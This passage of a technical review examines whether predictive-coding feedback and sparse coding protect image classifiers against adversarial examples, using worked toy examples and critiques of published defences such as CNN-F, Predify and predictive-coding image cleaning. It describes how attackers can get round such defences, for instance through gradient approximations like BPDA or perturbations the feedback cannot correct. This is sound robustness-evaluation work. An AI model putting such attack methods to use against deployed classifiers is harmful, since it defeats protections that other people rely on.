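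Some individual benchmarks correlated with robustness more strongly than the averages did. Robust networks tended to match recordings of how the second visual area, V2, responds to textures, and to classify objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Hoak and colleagues see these as properties worth training for. However, they computed 315 correlations, 105 at each of three budgets, and some would look strong by chance. The sample also included adversarially trained networks, so adversarial training could have produced both the robustness and the preference for shape.

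Adversarial robustness does not seem to make models categorize images more like people either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 of the top robust ImageNet models from RobustBench on 1,008 pictures generated with other models. The 17 models agreed with people's judgements between 60.7% and 73.2% of the time, when the highest agreement possible, given how consistent the human answers were, was about 86% to 88%. The more robust models were no closer to people than the less robust ones.

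## How predictive coding processes a perturbed input

We can work out what predictive feedback does to an adversarial picture inside an artificial network, regardless of how the brain uses feedback. Most networks with predictive feedback descend from a model of the visual cortex that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999. They wanted to explain why some neurons respond strongly to a short line but hardly at all when the line extends further, not to classify pictures or resist attacks. They proposed that these neurons carry prediction errors. Short lines in natural scenes are usually part of longer ones, so higher areas predict a long line better and less error remains.

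### Causes, predictions and errors

The model treats a picture x as produced by hidden causes, such as edges in particular places. The activity r of the first layer gives the strength of each cause. Feedback weights U turn this activity into a prediction of the picture, f(Ur), where f is an activation function. In the same way, a second layer produces a prediction p of the first layer's activity. The upward connections carry only the errors, x − f(Ur) and r − p.

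Squaring the errors and adding them up gives the network's energy. Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, restate it without the original's penalties on unlikely causes and large weights:

E = a‖x − f(Ur)‖² + b‖r − p‖².

The constants a and b set how much the errors at each level count. In the original model, errors count for less at levels where the assumed noise is greater.

Inference lowers the energy by changing r, with the picture and the weights held fixed. The derivative of E with respect to r is −2aUᵀD(x − f(Ur)) + 2b(r − p), where D holds the slopes of f. A step in the opposite direction, with the factor of 2 absorbed into the step size η, is

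r ← r + η[aUᵀD(x − f(Ur)) + b(p − r)].

The first term strengthens a cause if more of it would reduce the error in predicting the image. The second term pulls r towards the prediction from the layer above. All the layers repeat these updates until their activity stops changing.

Learning lowers the same energy by changing the weights, but much more slowly. Once r has settled, each feedback weight changes slightly, in proportion to the remaining error at its lower end times the activity at its upper end. A classifier under attack has normally finished learning, so only inference can correct its response to a particular image.

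### A network with two inputs

Suppose a single unit receives a "picture" x made of two numbers. Each number is a brightness relative to the average, so it can be negative. There is no second layer, and f leaves its input unchanged. The feedback weights are W = (0.8, 0.6), so activity r predicts the picture rW. Positive activity means "cat" and negative activity means "dog". The unit also has feedforward weights v = (0.2, 1.4), which give its first response, v·x.

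For the clean input (0.8, 0.6), the feedforward response is 0.16 + 0.84 = 1. The feedback weights also give W·x = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and an activity of 1 predicts the input exactly.

With the energy written as ½‖x − rW‖², its derivative with respect to r is −W·(x − rW). This equals −(W·x − r), because W·W = 1. With a step size of 0.5, the update is therefore

r ← r + 0.5(W·x − r).

Now suppose an attacker adds (0.72, −0.96), which changes the input to (1.52, −0.36). The feedforward response falls to 0.304 − 0.504 = −0.2, so the first answer is "dog". But W·x is still 1.216 − 0.216 = 1. Each update halves the distance between r and 1, taking r from −0.2 to 0.4, then 0.7, then 0.85, so the answer is right again after the first update.

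The correction works because the perturbation is at right angles to W. No value of r can produce any part of it, so it remains as prediction error and has no effect on the settled activity.

### What the feedback cannot remove

The attacker could instead subtract 1.2W from the clean input, which gives (−0.16, −0.12). This perturbation has the same Euclidean length as the first, 1.2, and also drives the feedforward response to −0.2. But an activity of −0.2 predicts this input perfectly, so there is no error to correct and the unit's output remains "dog".

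| Input | Feedforward response | Settled response | Length of remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Perturbed at right angles to W, (1.52, −0.36) | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Perturbed along W, (−0.16, −0.12) | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The smallest change that brings the feedforward response to zero has length 1/‖v‖, or about 0.71, and a larger change in the same direction flips the response's sign. For the settled response, the smallest such change has length 1/‖W‖, which is 1.0. Feedback therefore increases the length an attacker needs by about 41%, even though it completely undid the first attack. If the attacker's limit applies to each input separately, as an ℓ∞ budget does, the smallest sufficient budget rises only from 0.63 to 0.71.

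Feedback removes only the part of a perturbation that its generative model cannot produce, so good results on random noise are weak evidence of adversarial robustness. Suppose a linear model uses 100 independent causes to predict the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so only about 3% of its energy lies in directions the model can produce. An attacker who knows the model can put the whole perturbation in those directions. Choksi and colleagues showed that predictive feedback moves a network's internal activity towards its clean state, but they showed this for Gaussian noise.

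A more accurate generative model would not necessarily solve the problem. It has to be able to produce both cats and dogs, so it has to allow some route from one to the other. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that clean photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class, an accurate model will learn to produce those patterns too. Squared error on the pixels gives them little weight, but a trained classifier amplifies them in its higher layers, so feedback that reproduces the activity of those layers will probably reproduce the patterns as well.

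A second layer can also slow the correction if the perturbed forward sweep has already pushed it towards the wrong answer. In the first attack above, suppose the second layer predicts −0.2 and does not change. If its prediction has the same weight as the picture, r settles at 0.4 instead of 1. If it has five times the weight, r settles at 0, and with any more weight r settles below 0 and the answer stays wrong. In a full network the second layer would also revise its activity, and in this linear case both layers would eventually reach 1, but a network that runs for only a few steps may stop before then.

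### Three uses of the scheme

The least disruptive way to use predictive coding is to add feedback to an already trained classifier. Choksi and colleagues freeze the classifier's weights and train new feedback connections, through which each block of layers predicts the activity of the block below. The first forward pass gives exactly the original classifier's answer, and later iterations revise it. In their update, unlike Rao and Ballard's, the original feedforward signal contributes at every step, which they found made training more stable.

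That signal also brings back some of the original weakness. In the two-input example, if the feedforward signal and the error correction have equal weight, the first attack leaves r at 0.4, halfway between −0.2 and 1. The smallest input change that brings r to zero is about 0.89 long, compared with 0.71 without feedback and 1.0 with error correction alone.

A second use of predictive coding is to train the entire network in place of backpropagation, the standard method, which passes gradients back from the output layer by layer. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (Cardoni and Leroux, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which predictions run upwards from the picture to the label. Training fixes the input to a picture and the output to its correct label, lets the layers in between settle, and then adjusts the weights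 to reduce the remaining errors.

At test time, the network is not given a label. An ordinary forward pass sets each layer to exactly what the layer below predicts, so every error is zero, the energy is at its minimum, and inference changes nothing. As Cardoni and Leroux point out, the network then gives the same answer as a normal feedforward network with the same weights. Inference does not correct a perturbed image, so any extra robustness has to come from the weights learned in training. An attacker can use ordinary gradients without having to differentiate through an inference loop.

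This second use has also been hard to scale. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (Qi, Forasassi and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy drops markedly beyond five to seven layers, because the errors driving the weight updates become exponentially unequal between layers. The paper's modifications brought deeper networks to about the accuracy of similar ones trained by backpropagation. They remove an obstacle to using the method but do not give inference a role at test time.

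The third use is to clean the image before a separate classifier processes it. Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, first run a predictive coding network with its input fixed to the adversarial image. They then let the pixel values change to lower the network's energy, and pass the altered image to an unmodified classifier.

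In the two-input example, releasing the input after the first attack lets it move from (1.52, −0.36) back to (0.8, 0.6), which the feedforward weights classify correctly. After the second attack there is no error to move the input, so cleaning changes nothing. Ganjidoost and Orchard computed their attacks on the classifier alone. An attacker who ignores the cleaning network will find the second kind of perturbation only by chance, so their tests leave out the attacks this defence is least able to stop.

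### Training feedback to reconstruct or to classify

The effect of error correction depends on the feedback weights, which are trained to reconstruct activity by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual activity on clean images. If the clean inputs in the example are all multiples of (0.8, 0.6), this training yields the feedback weights W, and error correction then moves the activity towards values that account for clean inputs.

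Training for classification only requires the final answer to be right. If the feedback weights were equal to the feedforward weights, (0.2, 1.4), the same gradient descent would settle at half the feedforward response. On the clean input r would be 0.5, which still means "cat", but the predicted picture would be (0.1, 0.7), which looks nothing like the real one. After the first attack r would be −0.1, and the smallest change that brings the response to zero would still have length 0.71. Training on labelled clean pictures therefore does not distinguish these useless feedback weights from W.

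Choksi and colleagues reran the code for an earlier predictive coding network by Wen and colleagues, who had trained both the feedforward and the feedback weights to classify correctly at the last time step. On CIFAR-100, the network's accuracy was at chance level in the early steps and rose only in the last few. Its total reconstruction error grew exponentially over the steps, although inference is supposed to reduce it. The network had learned a sequence of computations that ended in the right label, which only loosely counts as predictive coding. A better-tuned feedforward version matched its final accuracy.

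*On the role of feedback in visual processing* (Alamia, Choksi and colleagues, 2021) compared the two objectives in a small network with three convolutional layers. The version with feedback trained to reconstruct was more accurate on noisy pictures than the version trained to classify. The objective may not account for all of this difference, because the reconstruction version learned its feedforward weights beforehand, while the classification version learned its feedforward and feedback weights together over ten time steps. A network can also be trained on both objectives at once, as Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020) did in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*.

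Alamia and colleagues also attacked their network with the feedback loop unrolled, so the attack could take the loop into account. Fooling networks with stronger top-down predictions required larger perturbations. Correcting a layer's activity with errors from below did not help, and adding this correction to a network that already had top-down predictions made it slightly less robust. Alamia and colleagues suggest that the errors emphasise the perturbation, which the feedback never learned to account for. This differs from the two-input example, where error correction from below provided all of the defence because the perturbation was exactly at right angles to W and contributed nothing to the correction. An attack on the unrolled network can search for perturbations that the error signal carries upwards.

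### What the stability theorems cover

Mali, Salvatori and Ororbia (2024), in *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks*, argue that networks trained by predictive coding are robust because of how they minimise energy. They split the energy into the loss at the output, L, and the leftover prediction errors of the hidden layers, R. They rely mainly on the total energy being a Lyapunov function, which means that it keeps falling as the network changes and is lowest at the network's resting point.

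The theorems require strong assumptions. The activation function and its first few derivatives must change gradually, which rules out ReLU but allows the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. The energy must also have a strict minimum, which overparameterised networks often lack because they have connected regions of equally good weights instead of one isolated best setting. The proof that the activity converges also requires the minimum energy to be zero. When the input and the label are both fixed during training, the energy can be zero only if the network already predicts the label perfectly.

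The theorem that bears the name "robustness" concerns the weights. Let θ* be the trained weights, and suppose that something moves them by a small amount Δθ. If training then continues, the theorem bounds their distance from θ* at time t:

‖θ(t) − θ*‖ ≤ C·e^(−λt)·‖Δθ‖ + O(s),

where C and λ are positive constants and s is the size of the perturbation. Mali and colleagues interpret this as exponential recovery. But the last term does not shrink with time, so the inequality as written guarantees only that the weights stay within some multiple of the original disturbance.

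The proof of exponential recovery has a gap too. It assumes that the gradient of R is at most K times the distance from θ*, then treats the gradient as exactly K times that distance. The gradient could be much smaller, which would make recovery slower. For example, if a network has a single weight, θ, and both L and R equal θ⁴, the theorem's conditions hold close to zero, but each halving of the weight's distance from zero takes four times as long as the one before. Under exponential recovery, each halving would take the same time.

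Even a repaired theorem would not cover adversarial examples, because it concerns changes to the weights of a network that is still learning, while an attacker changes the input to a network whose weights are fixed. The paper's formal definitions of robustness require only that the output stay close with high probability under small random perturbations of the input. None of the theorems bounds the effect of the worst input perturbation up to a given size, although the appendix presents resistance to adversarial attacks as a benefit of stability.

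The results about activity guarantee that the network converges to the resting point for whatever picture it receives. Changing the picture moves that point, so these results do not fill the gap. In the two-input example, the unit converges quickly and reliably to a stable value of −0.2 after the second attack, but this is the wrong answer.

The experiments by Mali and colleagues measured training speed and clean accuracy, not accuracy under attack. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) includes a perturbation test, but it changes the network's weights, not its input. In that test, a toy network trained by predictive coding tolerated random weight changes better than one trained by backpropagation. Training can also be unstable in practice. In *Single State Update Predictive Coding training for Time Series Forecasting*, Cardoni and Leroux (2026) trained a network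 with smooth activation functions to predict the next frame of a moving digit. Ordinary predictive coding with five inference steps diverged when the digit abruptly changed direction or identity. The theorems describe continuous movement down an energy surface, and five finite steps can behave quite differently.

A guarantee against worst-case perturbations has to limit how much the output can change when the input changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with such guarantees, explains the usual approach, which combines the margin (the winning score's lead over its closest competitor) with the Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of change in the output to change in the input). In the two-input example, the clean response is 1 away from changing sign. The settled response has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so no perturbation shorter than 1.0 can change its sign. The feedforward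 response has a constant of √2, so its guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than 0.71.

For a deep predictive network, the corresponding calculation has to bound how far the resting point moves when the input changes. That distance depends on how sharply the energy curves around the resting point. If the energy is nearly flat in some direction, a tiny change to the image can move the resting point a long way, even if the network settles there reliably.

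## Classifiers with predictive feedback under attack

It is hard to calculate how far the resting point of a deep network can move, so researchers have mostly attacked classifiers with predictive feedback and counted the errors. In most of these experiments, the network made fewer errors with feedback than without it. But feedback also makes a network harder to attack effectively, so some of the improvement may come from weaker attacks rather than greater robustness.

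### Checking the label against the picture

The most promising results come from CNN-F, a convolutional network that Huang and colleagues trained both to classify pictures and to regenerate their features. It works with three quantities. The features h are what the first few layers extract from the picture, and y is the label. The latent variables z are on-off switches that record details the label leaves out, such as which units were active. A generative model assigns a probability to every combination of the three. Huang and colleagues call a combination (ĥ, ŷ, ẑ) self-consistent if each part is the most probable one given the other two:

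ŷ = argmax p(y | ĥ, ẑ), ĥ = argmax p(h | ŷ, ẑ), ẑ = argmax p(z | ĥ, ŷ).

The generated features should also match the ones extracted from the picture. However, a generative model can have several self-consistent combinations of label and features. For a perturbed picture of a panda, the definition allows one in which the label is "gibbon" and the features have shifted to match.

The first pass through CNN-F is the same as in an ordinary ReLU network. Feedback then runs down from the label and gives every unit a generated value g. In the next forward pass, a unit with summed input f uses an activation function called AdaReLU:

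AdaReLU(f) = max(f, 0) if g ≥ 0, and max(−f, 0) if g < 0.

AdaReLU outputs the absolute value of f if f and g have the same sign, and zero otherwise. Suppose a perturbation raises f from −0.1 to 0.4. An ordinary ReLU's output would rise from 0 to 0.4. If g stays negative, AdaReLU's output only falls from 0.1 to 0, so less of the perturbation gets through. But if the perturbation has also turned g positive, AdaReLU outputs the full 0.4. After each round, the features move part of the way towards the generated ones, and the forward pass repeats.

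Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a network with these sign-switching functions computes exactly the generative model's probability for each label, given the features and switches. One assumption is that all classes are equally common. The proof explains the odd shape of AdaReLU, but it gives no bound on the effect of a worst-case perturbation.

The first experiment used a small CNN-F trained on clean images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. Under a 40-step PGD attack, it was more accurate than a plain network, and its answers improved from one iteration to the next. But the attack targeted the output of the first pass, so the later iterations only had to undo a perturbation that wasn't designed to fool them.

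For CIFAR-10, they used a 40-layer Wide ResNet, a standard convolutional design, with adversarial training. They generated the adversarial examples with a seven-step PGD attack on the first pass. The training loss penalised classification errors on clean and adversarial images, as well as the distance between the features generated from an adversarial image and those of its clean original. At test time, they either took the prediction from the last of two iterations or averaged the logits over all iterations.

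The attacks on the finished networks were PGD, a transfer attack computed on the plain network, and SPSA. SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing the network's outputs for randomly altered pictures, so it does not need the network's gradients. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 8/255, averaged over three training runs.

| Network | Clean | PGD on first pass | PGD on whole network | SPSA on first pass | SPSA on whole network | Transfer |
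|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79.09% | 42.31% | 42.31% | 66.61% | 66.61% | – |
| CNN-F, last iteration | 78.68% | 48.90% | 49.35% | 68.75% | 51.46% | 66.19% |
| CNN-F, average | 80.27% | 48.72% | 55.02% | 71.56% | 58.83% | 67.09% |

CNN-F's lowest accuracy across these attacks was 48.90% when reading the last iteration and 48.72% when averaging, compared with 42.31% for the plain network. The other configurations that Huang and colleagues tried also beat the plain network, with lowest accuracies of 44.60% to 47.97%. Feedback helped less on Fashion-MNIST, where adversarially trained networks faced a budget of 0.1. CNN-F's lowest accuracy there was 78.34% when reading the last iteration and 79.55% when averaging, compared with 77.09% for the plain network.

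Part of the gain could come from the training loss, which pulls the features of an adversarial picture towards those of the clean original. This is itself a form of robustness training, and a plain network has no feedback through which to do it. A fairer baseline would have penalised the distance between the plain network's features for the two pictures.

### An attack on the whole network should be at least as strong

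Huang and colleagues report that attacks on the whole unrolled network were generally weaker than attacks on its first pass. They give two reasons. AdaReLU jumps when g changes sign, so the attacker has to approximate its gradient. The unrolled network is also several times deeper than the plain one, so the gradient has to pass through a longer chain of computations.

Both are reasons to distrust the attack. An attacker who targets the whole network may use any perturbation within the budget, including those the first-pass attack found, so a good attack on the whole network can never leave accuracy higher than the first-pass attack does. In one configuration, however, accuracy was 45.61% under the first-pass attack and 67.44% under the whole-network attack. The whole-network attack therefore failed on at least 21.8% of the test images where the first-pass attack succeeded.

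The SPSA results also point to gradient masking. When CNN-F's output is taken after the last iteration, accuracy is 51.46% under SPSA on the whole network and 68.75% under SPSA on the first pass. This is the expected order, and it appears only when the attack doesn't use the network's gradients. On the plain network, exact gradients make PGD stronger than SPSA by 24 percentage points. On the whole CNN-F, the difference is only two points, and in another configuration it is 0.04 points. The gradients through the feedback loop seem to have helped PGD very little.

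If using exact gradients also lowered CNN-F's accuracy by 24 points, it would fall to about 27%. This extrapolation is crude because the two networks differ in other ways, but CNN-F's true accuracy could easily be below the plain network's 42.31%.

Huang and colleagues suggest choosing a configuration according to what the attacker can see. An attacker without access to the intermediate answers has to attack the whole network, and in that case they say one may prefer the configurations that score well under that attack. This seems risky, because such a configuration may score well only because its gradients are worse. An attacker can get around that with a smooth approximation to AdaReLU, or by starting from the perturbations that the first-pass attack finds on a copy of the network.

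The "lowest accuracy" is also more generous than the AutoAttack standard, because it is the lowest average for any single attack. AutoAttack counts a picture as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. Combining the existing attacks this way would lower CNN-F's score, unless one of them had already fooled the network on every picture that the others did.

### Feedback added to a finished classifier

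Choksi and colleagues added feedback to two classifiers already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and the more recent EfficientNetB0, using a software package they call Predify. They did not use adversarial training. Each block of layers updates its activity eₙ according to

eₙ(t+1) = βFₙ(eₙ₋₁(t+1)) + λdₙ(t) + (1 − β − λ)eₙ(t) − α∇εₙ₋₁(t).

The first term is the block's feedforward computation, Fₙ, applied to the block below. The second is the prediction dₙ from the block above, and the third keeps some of the block's current activity. The last term reduces εₙ₋₁, the error in predicting the block below.

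The main experiments used β = 0.8 and λ = 0.1 instead of the package's defaults of 0.3 for both, with α = 0.01 in either case. These coefficients determine how much the feedback can change. If we ignore the error correction, a block's activity settles at (βF + λd)/(β + λ), where F is the feedforward signal and d is the prediction. The defaults weight F and d equally, but the experiments gave F eight-ninths of the weight, so the attacked networks were still rather close to the original classifiers.

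Choksi and colleagues attacked the network on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that it classified correctly at every time step. Their targeted attacks, which try to make the network give one particular wrong answer, kept the same target at all time steps. The attacks included the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start, and PGD with a random start and an ℓ2 budget. On 100 pictures, they also attacked EfficientNetB0 with HopSkipJump, a query-based attack that uses only the network's final decision.

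Choksi and colleagues report the attacks' success rate at each time step relative to step zero, where the network is identical to the original classifier. On average, the attacks succeeded less often as the feedback ran for longer, although the trend reversed at some budgets. The absolute curves show that later time steps required only slightly larger perturbations to fool the network. The researchers say that the models "remain far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses", which they attribute to not using adversarial training and not tuning the coefficients for each attack.

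Selecting the pictures this way makes the time steps comparable, but it leaves out every picture that feedback caused the network to misclassify before any attack. After 15 steps, EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 77.29% to 75.35%. Targeted attacks also understate an attacker's chances, since an untargeted attack succeeds with any of the 999 wrong classes and can often use a smaller perturbation.

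Running the feedback for longer also deepens the network, which can weaken a gradient attack that accounts for the loop. The HopSkipJump results do not have this problem, and they also improved on average, so they are some evidence of a real effect. But a test on 100 pictures cannot measure a small effect precisely, and query-based attacks tend to be weaker than a well-designed white-box attack.

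Alamia and colleagues dealt with the depth problem better in their small three-layer network. They unrolled every version, including the feedforward one, for ten time steps, so all the attacked networks were equally deep. Stronger top-down predictions made this network harder to fool, but error correction did not. They measured the median perturbation that targeted BIM and PGD attacks needed to succeed under the ℓ∞ norm. A rise in the median shows that a typical picture became harder to attack, but it does not give the share of pictures that survive at a fixed budget such as 8/255. Equal depth also does not guarantee gradients that are equally useful to the attacker, because the feedforward version has no feedback loop for them to pass through.

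### Why feedback does better against noise

Predictive feedback has worked better against random noise, but the benefit still depends on the coefficients. With the fixed coefficients, the accuracy of Choksi and colleagues' version of EfficientNetB0 rose from 17.03% to 23.59% under the heaviest Gaussian noise for which they give accuracies. Under lighter noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy fell slightly, from 57.66% to 56.24%.

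They then tested both networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Feedback reduced errors for several kinds of added noise but did not improve the overall corruption score until they tuned the coefficients on images with Gaussian noise. The tuned networks still relied heavily on the feedforward signal. In EfficientNetB0, β was between 0.73 and 1.0 in every block, and the last block used no feedback.

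Alamia and colleagues studied the tuning by freezing their networks' weights and optimising the coefficients separately for each type and level of noise. As the noise increased, the optimiser increased the influence of the top-down predictions. In deeper networks this happened mainly in the lower layers, where expectations about the object can still influence the processing of edges and textures. Their three-layer network also outperformed four feedforward networks under noise. Three of those networks had more layers, more features or larger filters, so a modest increase in size did not provide the same benefit.

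When each block had its own coefficients, feedback raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 by about 6% under the most severe corruptions, and that of EfficientNetB0 on ImageNet by more than 20% under the heaviest Gaussian noise. But these coefficients were chosen for the same noise used to test the networks. Choksi and colleagues struggled to find a single set that would work for ResNets across all noise types. A defender who does not know the attack in advance cannot choose coefficients to suit it.

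The optimiser increased the coefficient of the error-correction term as the noise grew, which suggests that correcting errors from below helps with noisy pictures. The same term gave no protection against adversarial perturbations, presumably because an attacker, unlike random noise, can avoid the directions that feedback corrects.

A 2025 follow-up to Predify, *Analysing the impact of brain-inspired predictive coding dynamics*, is also limited to noise. Choksi, Zalaffi and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of a picture that most influence a classifier's answer. On noisy pictures, feedback brought the highlighted regions closer to the object's outline. On ordinary pictures, the overlap improved for a few time steps and then declined, so running the feedback for longer is not always better.

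### Attacks that leave out the feedback

Some researchers compute perturbations on a separate network and then test them on networks with feedback. Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, an otherwise careful comparison. They trained recurrent networks with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, with or without a feedback connection from the top layer to the bottom one. Both kinds had about 1.6 million parameters, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. They trained half of the networks with dropout, which randomly silenced units with a probability of one half. They trained ten networks of each of the four types so that a single lucky initialisation could not determine the outcome.

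The networks with both feedback and dropout were the most accurate under stronger perturbations. Without dropout, feedback helped against strong adversarial perturbations but reduced accuracy under Gaussian noise. The networks were trained to classify, not to predict their own lower-layer activity, so their feedback is not predictive coding in the strict sense.

The adversarial examples were made with a single step of the fast gradient sign method on a small two-layer network, with perturbation sizes from 0.01 to 0.05. This is about the weakest attack in common use, and it uses no information about the network under test. A network can do well on transferred examples because it differs from the source network. Recurrent networks with feedback presumably differ more from a two-layer feedforward network than recurrent networks without it, so part of their advantage may come from poor transfer.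 A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack through all ten time steps would test whether the advantage remains when the attack uses the tested network's own gradients.

Ganjidoost and Orchard used predictive coding to clean pictures before classification, and they also attacked only the classifier. Their cleaning network for CIFAR-10 had two hidden layers of 512 and 16 units and was trained on 5,000 pictures. When used as a classifier, it labelled only 22.59% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 72.52% for the convolutional classifier it was supposed to protect.

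They divided the pictures according to whether the cleaning network classified the clean version correctly. Besides FGSM, BIM and PGD, they used an attack by Carlini and Wagner (C&W) that searches for a small perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. The table gives the convolutional classifier's error rates on the resulting pictures.

| Cleaning network's answer on the clean picture | Attack | Errors before cleaning | Errors after cleaning |
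|---|---|---|---|
| Right | C&W | 99.96% | 17.48% |
| Right | Average of FGSM, BIM and PGD | 76.13% | 53.23% |
| Wrong | C&W | 100.00% | 8.00% |
| Wrong | Average of FGSM, BIM and PGD | 78.07% | 59.80% |

Ganjidoost and Orchard claim in their abstract that robustness improves by about 65% on CIFAR-10. This figure appears to be the average recovery rate for successful C&W examples on two classifiers, 83% for the convolutional one and 48% for a fully connected one. Against the other three attacks, the protected classifier still misclassified more than half of the images. They call the method ineffective against these attacks and leave explaining why to future work.

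A likely reason is that C&W searches for the smallest perturbation that works, so its examples lie only just across the boundary between two classes, and almost any further change to the picture may move it back. FGSM, BIM and PGD use much more of the budget and can push the picture well past the boundary. Two other results support this explanation. Blurring the pictures also recovered some of the C&W examples, although usually fewer than cleaning did. Cleaning also worked at least as well against C&W on pictures that the cleaning network could not classify as on those it could, which suggests that recovery did not depend on recognising what the picture showed.

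An attacker who knows about the cleaning step would look for a perturbation that still causes an error after cleaning, rather than stop at the classifier's boundary. According to Ganjidoost and Orchard, the cleaning network moves a picture towards a nearby low-energy state, so if a perturbation has carried the picture into the region around a wrong state, cleaning moves it further in the wrong direction. The attacker therefore only has to reach such a region, and a network that misclassifies more than three-quarters of unperturbed CIFAR-10 pictures probably has many such regions close by.

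The attacker does not need good gradients through the cleaning process either. With BPDA, they could compute the gradient as if the cleaning step left the picture unchanged, which is a reasonable approximation as long as the cleaned picture looks much like the original. The diffusion-based purifiers that collapsed under better attacks were far more capable models of natural pictures than this one, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

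The cleaning network also provides some evidence about networks trained by predictive coding throughout, because Ganjidoost and Orchard recorded how it classified the adversarial pictures itself. Among the CIFAR-10 pictures it had classified correctly, it misclassified only 15.34% of the C&W examples computed on the convolutional classifier, and 11.33% of the examples from the other attacks. These examples had fooled the convolutional classifier far more often. But this is another transfer test between very different networks. A model that relies on little more than the coarse colours and layout of a picture may be unaffected by perturbations computed on another network and still be easy to fool with perturbations computed on itself. Testing this would require attacking the predictive coding network directly.

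### Competition between classifying and reconstructing

Better feedback requires more than better reconstruction, because in most of these designs the same layers have to support both reconstruction and classification, and the two tasks need different information. A classifier can discard the exact shape and colour of a cat once it has recognised the animal, but feedback needs those details to predict the picture.

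Rathjens and Wiskott (2024), in *Classification and Reconstruction Processes in Deep Predictive Coding Networks*, measured this conflict. They did not use predictive coding networks, which are hard to train and vary widely in design. They built simpler networks in which an encoder compresses the picture into a shared layer, from which one branch predicts the label and another reconstructs the picture. The encoder minimised

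L = λ·L_MSE + (1 − λ)·L_CE,

where L_MSE is the squared reconstruction error, L_CE is the classification loss, and λ sets the balance between them. Rathjens and Wiskott trained about 10,000 networks of three different designs on CIFAR-10 and two simpler collections, with λ ranging from 0 to 1.

Classification was best when the encoder trained only to classify, and reconstruction was generally best when it trained only to reconstruct. Classification accuracy fell sharply only when λ was close to 1, so a network could learn to reconstruct fairly well while losing little accuracy. A larger shared layer or a more complex network nearly removed the trade-off, which suggests that the two tasks compete for limited capacity.

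Predify avoids the competition during training because it freezes the classifier and trains only the feedback. But the feedback has to reconstruct pictures from features learned for classification alone. When Rathjens and Wiskott did the equivalent with a shared layer of only three units, the reconstructions lost their individual details and looked like typical members of each class. This would be a serious problem under attack, because if a perturbation has already moved the higher layers towards "dog", feedback of this kind will predict a typical dog and reinforce the error. The effect is probably much weaker in the intermediate layers of real classifiers, which have far more capacity, and should be strongest near the output, where the layers retain the least detail.

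The study included no attacks, and a small loss of clean accuracy could be worth accepting for more robustness. But the finding affects how researchers should compare networks with and without feedback. If a network needs additional units to reconstruct pictures without becoming a worse classifier, it should be compared with a feedforward network that has the same additional units and was trained against equally strong attacks.

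## Competition within a layer: sparse coding and lateral inhibition

Besides receiving feedback from higher areas, cells in the visual system have many connections to other cells at the same stage, and an active cell inhibits its neighbours through many of these connections. This lateral inhibition makes a layer recurrent even without feedback from above. Research on whether it protects against adversarial examples has mostly used sparse coding, which reconstructs an image with only a few active units.

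### How competing units settle

Sparse coding treats a picture s as a weighted sum of patterns plus noise. Each unit k has its own pattern Φₖ, and its activity aₖ is the amount of that pattern in the reconstruction. The set of patterns is known as the dictionary. For a given picture, the layer looks for the activities that minimise

E = ½‖s − Σₖ aₖΦₖ‖² + λ Σₖ |aₖ|.

The first term is a squared reconstruction error, like the one in predictive coding. The second penalises activity, and a larger λ leaves fewer units active. The dictionary usually contains more patterns than the picture has pixels, so many combinations of patterns reconstruct the picture about equally well, and the penalty favours the ones that need little activity.

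The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Christopher Rozell and colleagues published in 2008, finds these activities with a recurrent network. In the version that Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, used, each unit has an internal state uₖ that follows

τ duₖ/dt = Φₖ·s − Σₙ≠ₖ (Φₖ·Φₙ)aₙ − uₖ, with aₖ = max(uₖ − λ, 0).

The constant τ sets how fast the state changes. The term Φₖ·s raises the state of a unit whose pattern matches the picture. The sum is the inhibition from the other active units, which is strongest between units with similar patterns. The last term makes the state decay. A unit becomes active only when its state exceeds λ, and the process runs until the activities stop changing. Learning then shifts each active unit's pattern to reduce the remaining reconstruction error, which requires no labels.

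For example, suppose unit A has the pattern (1, 0), unit B has the pattern (0.6, 0.8), and the threshold λ is 0.1. The input (1, 0) matches A's pattern with strength 1 and B's with strength 0.6. Without inhibition, the units' outputs would settle at 0.9 and 0.5. With inhibition, A's output still settles at 0.9, but it lowers B's state by 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, from 0.6 to 0.06, which is below the threshold, so B outputs 0.

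### Flat and bent iso-response surfaces

An iso-response surface is a set of inputs that all give a unit the same output. An ordinary unit computes g(w·s), where w holds its weights, s is the input and g is its activation function. Adding a perturbation e at right angles to w leaves w·s unchanged, so the output stays the same whatever g is. The surface is therefore flat and at right angles to w. Replacing ReLU with a sigmoid changes the output on each surface but leaves the surface flat. Ordinary units can produce curved surfaces only when stacked in several layers.

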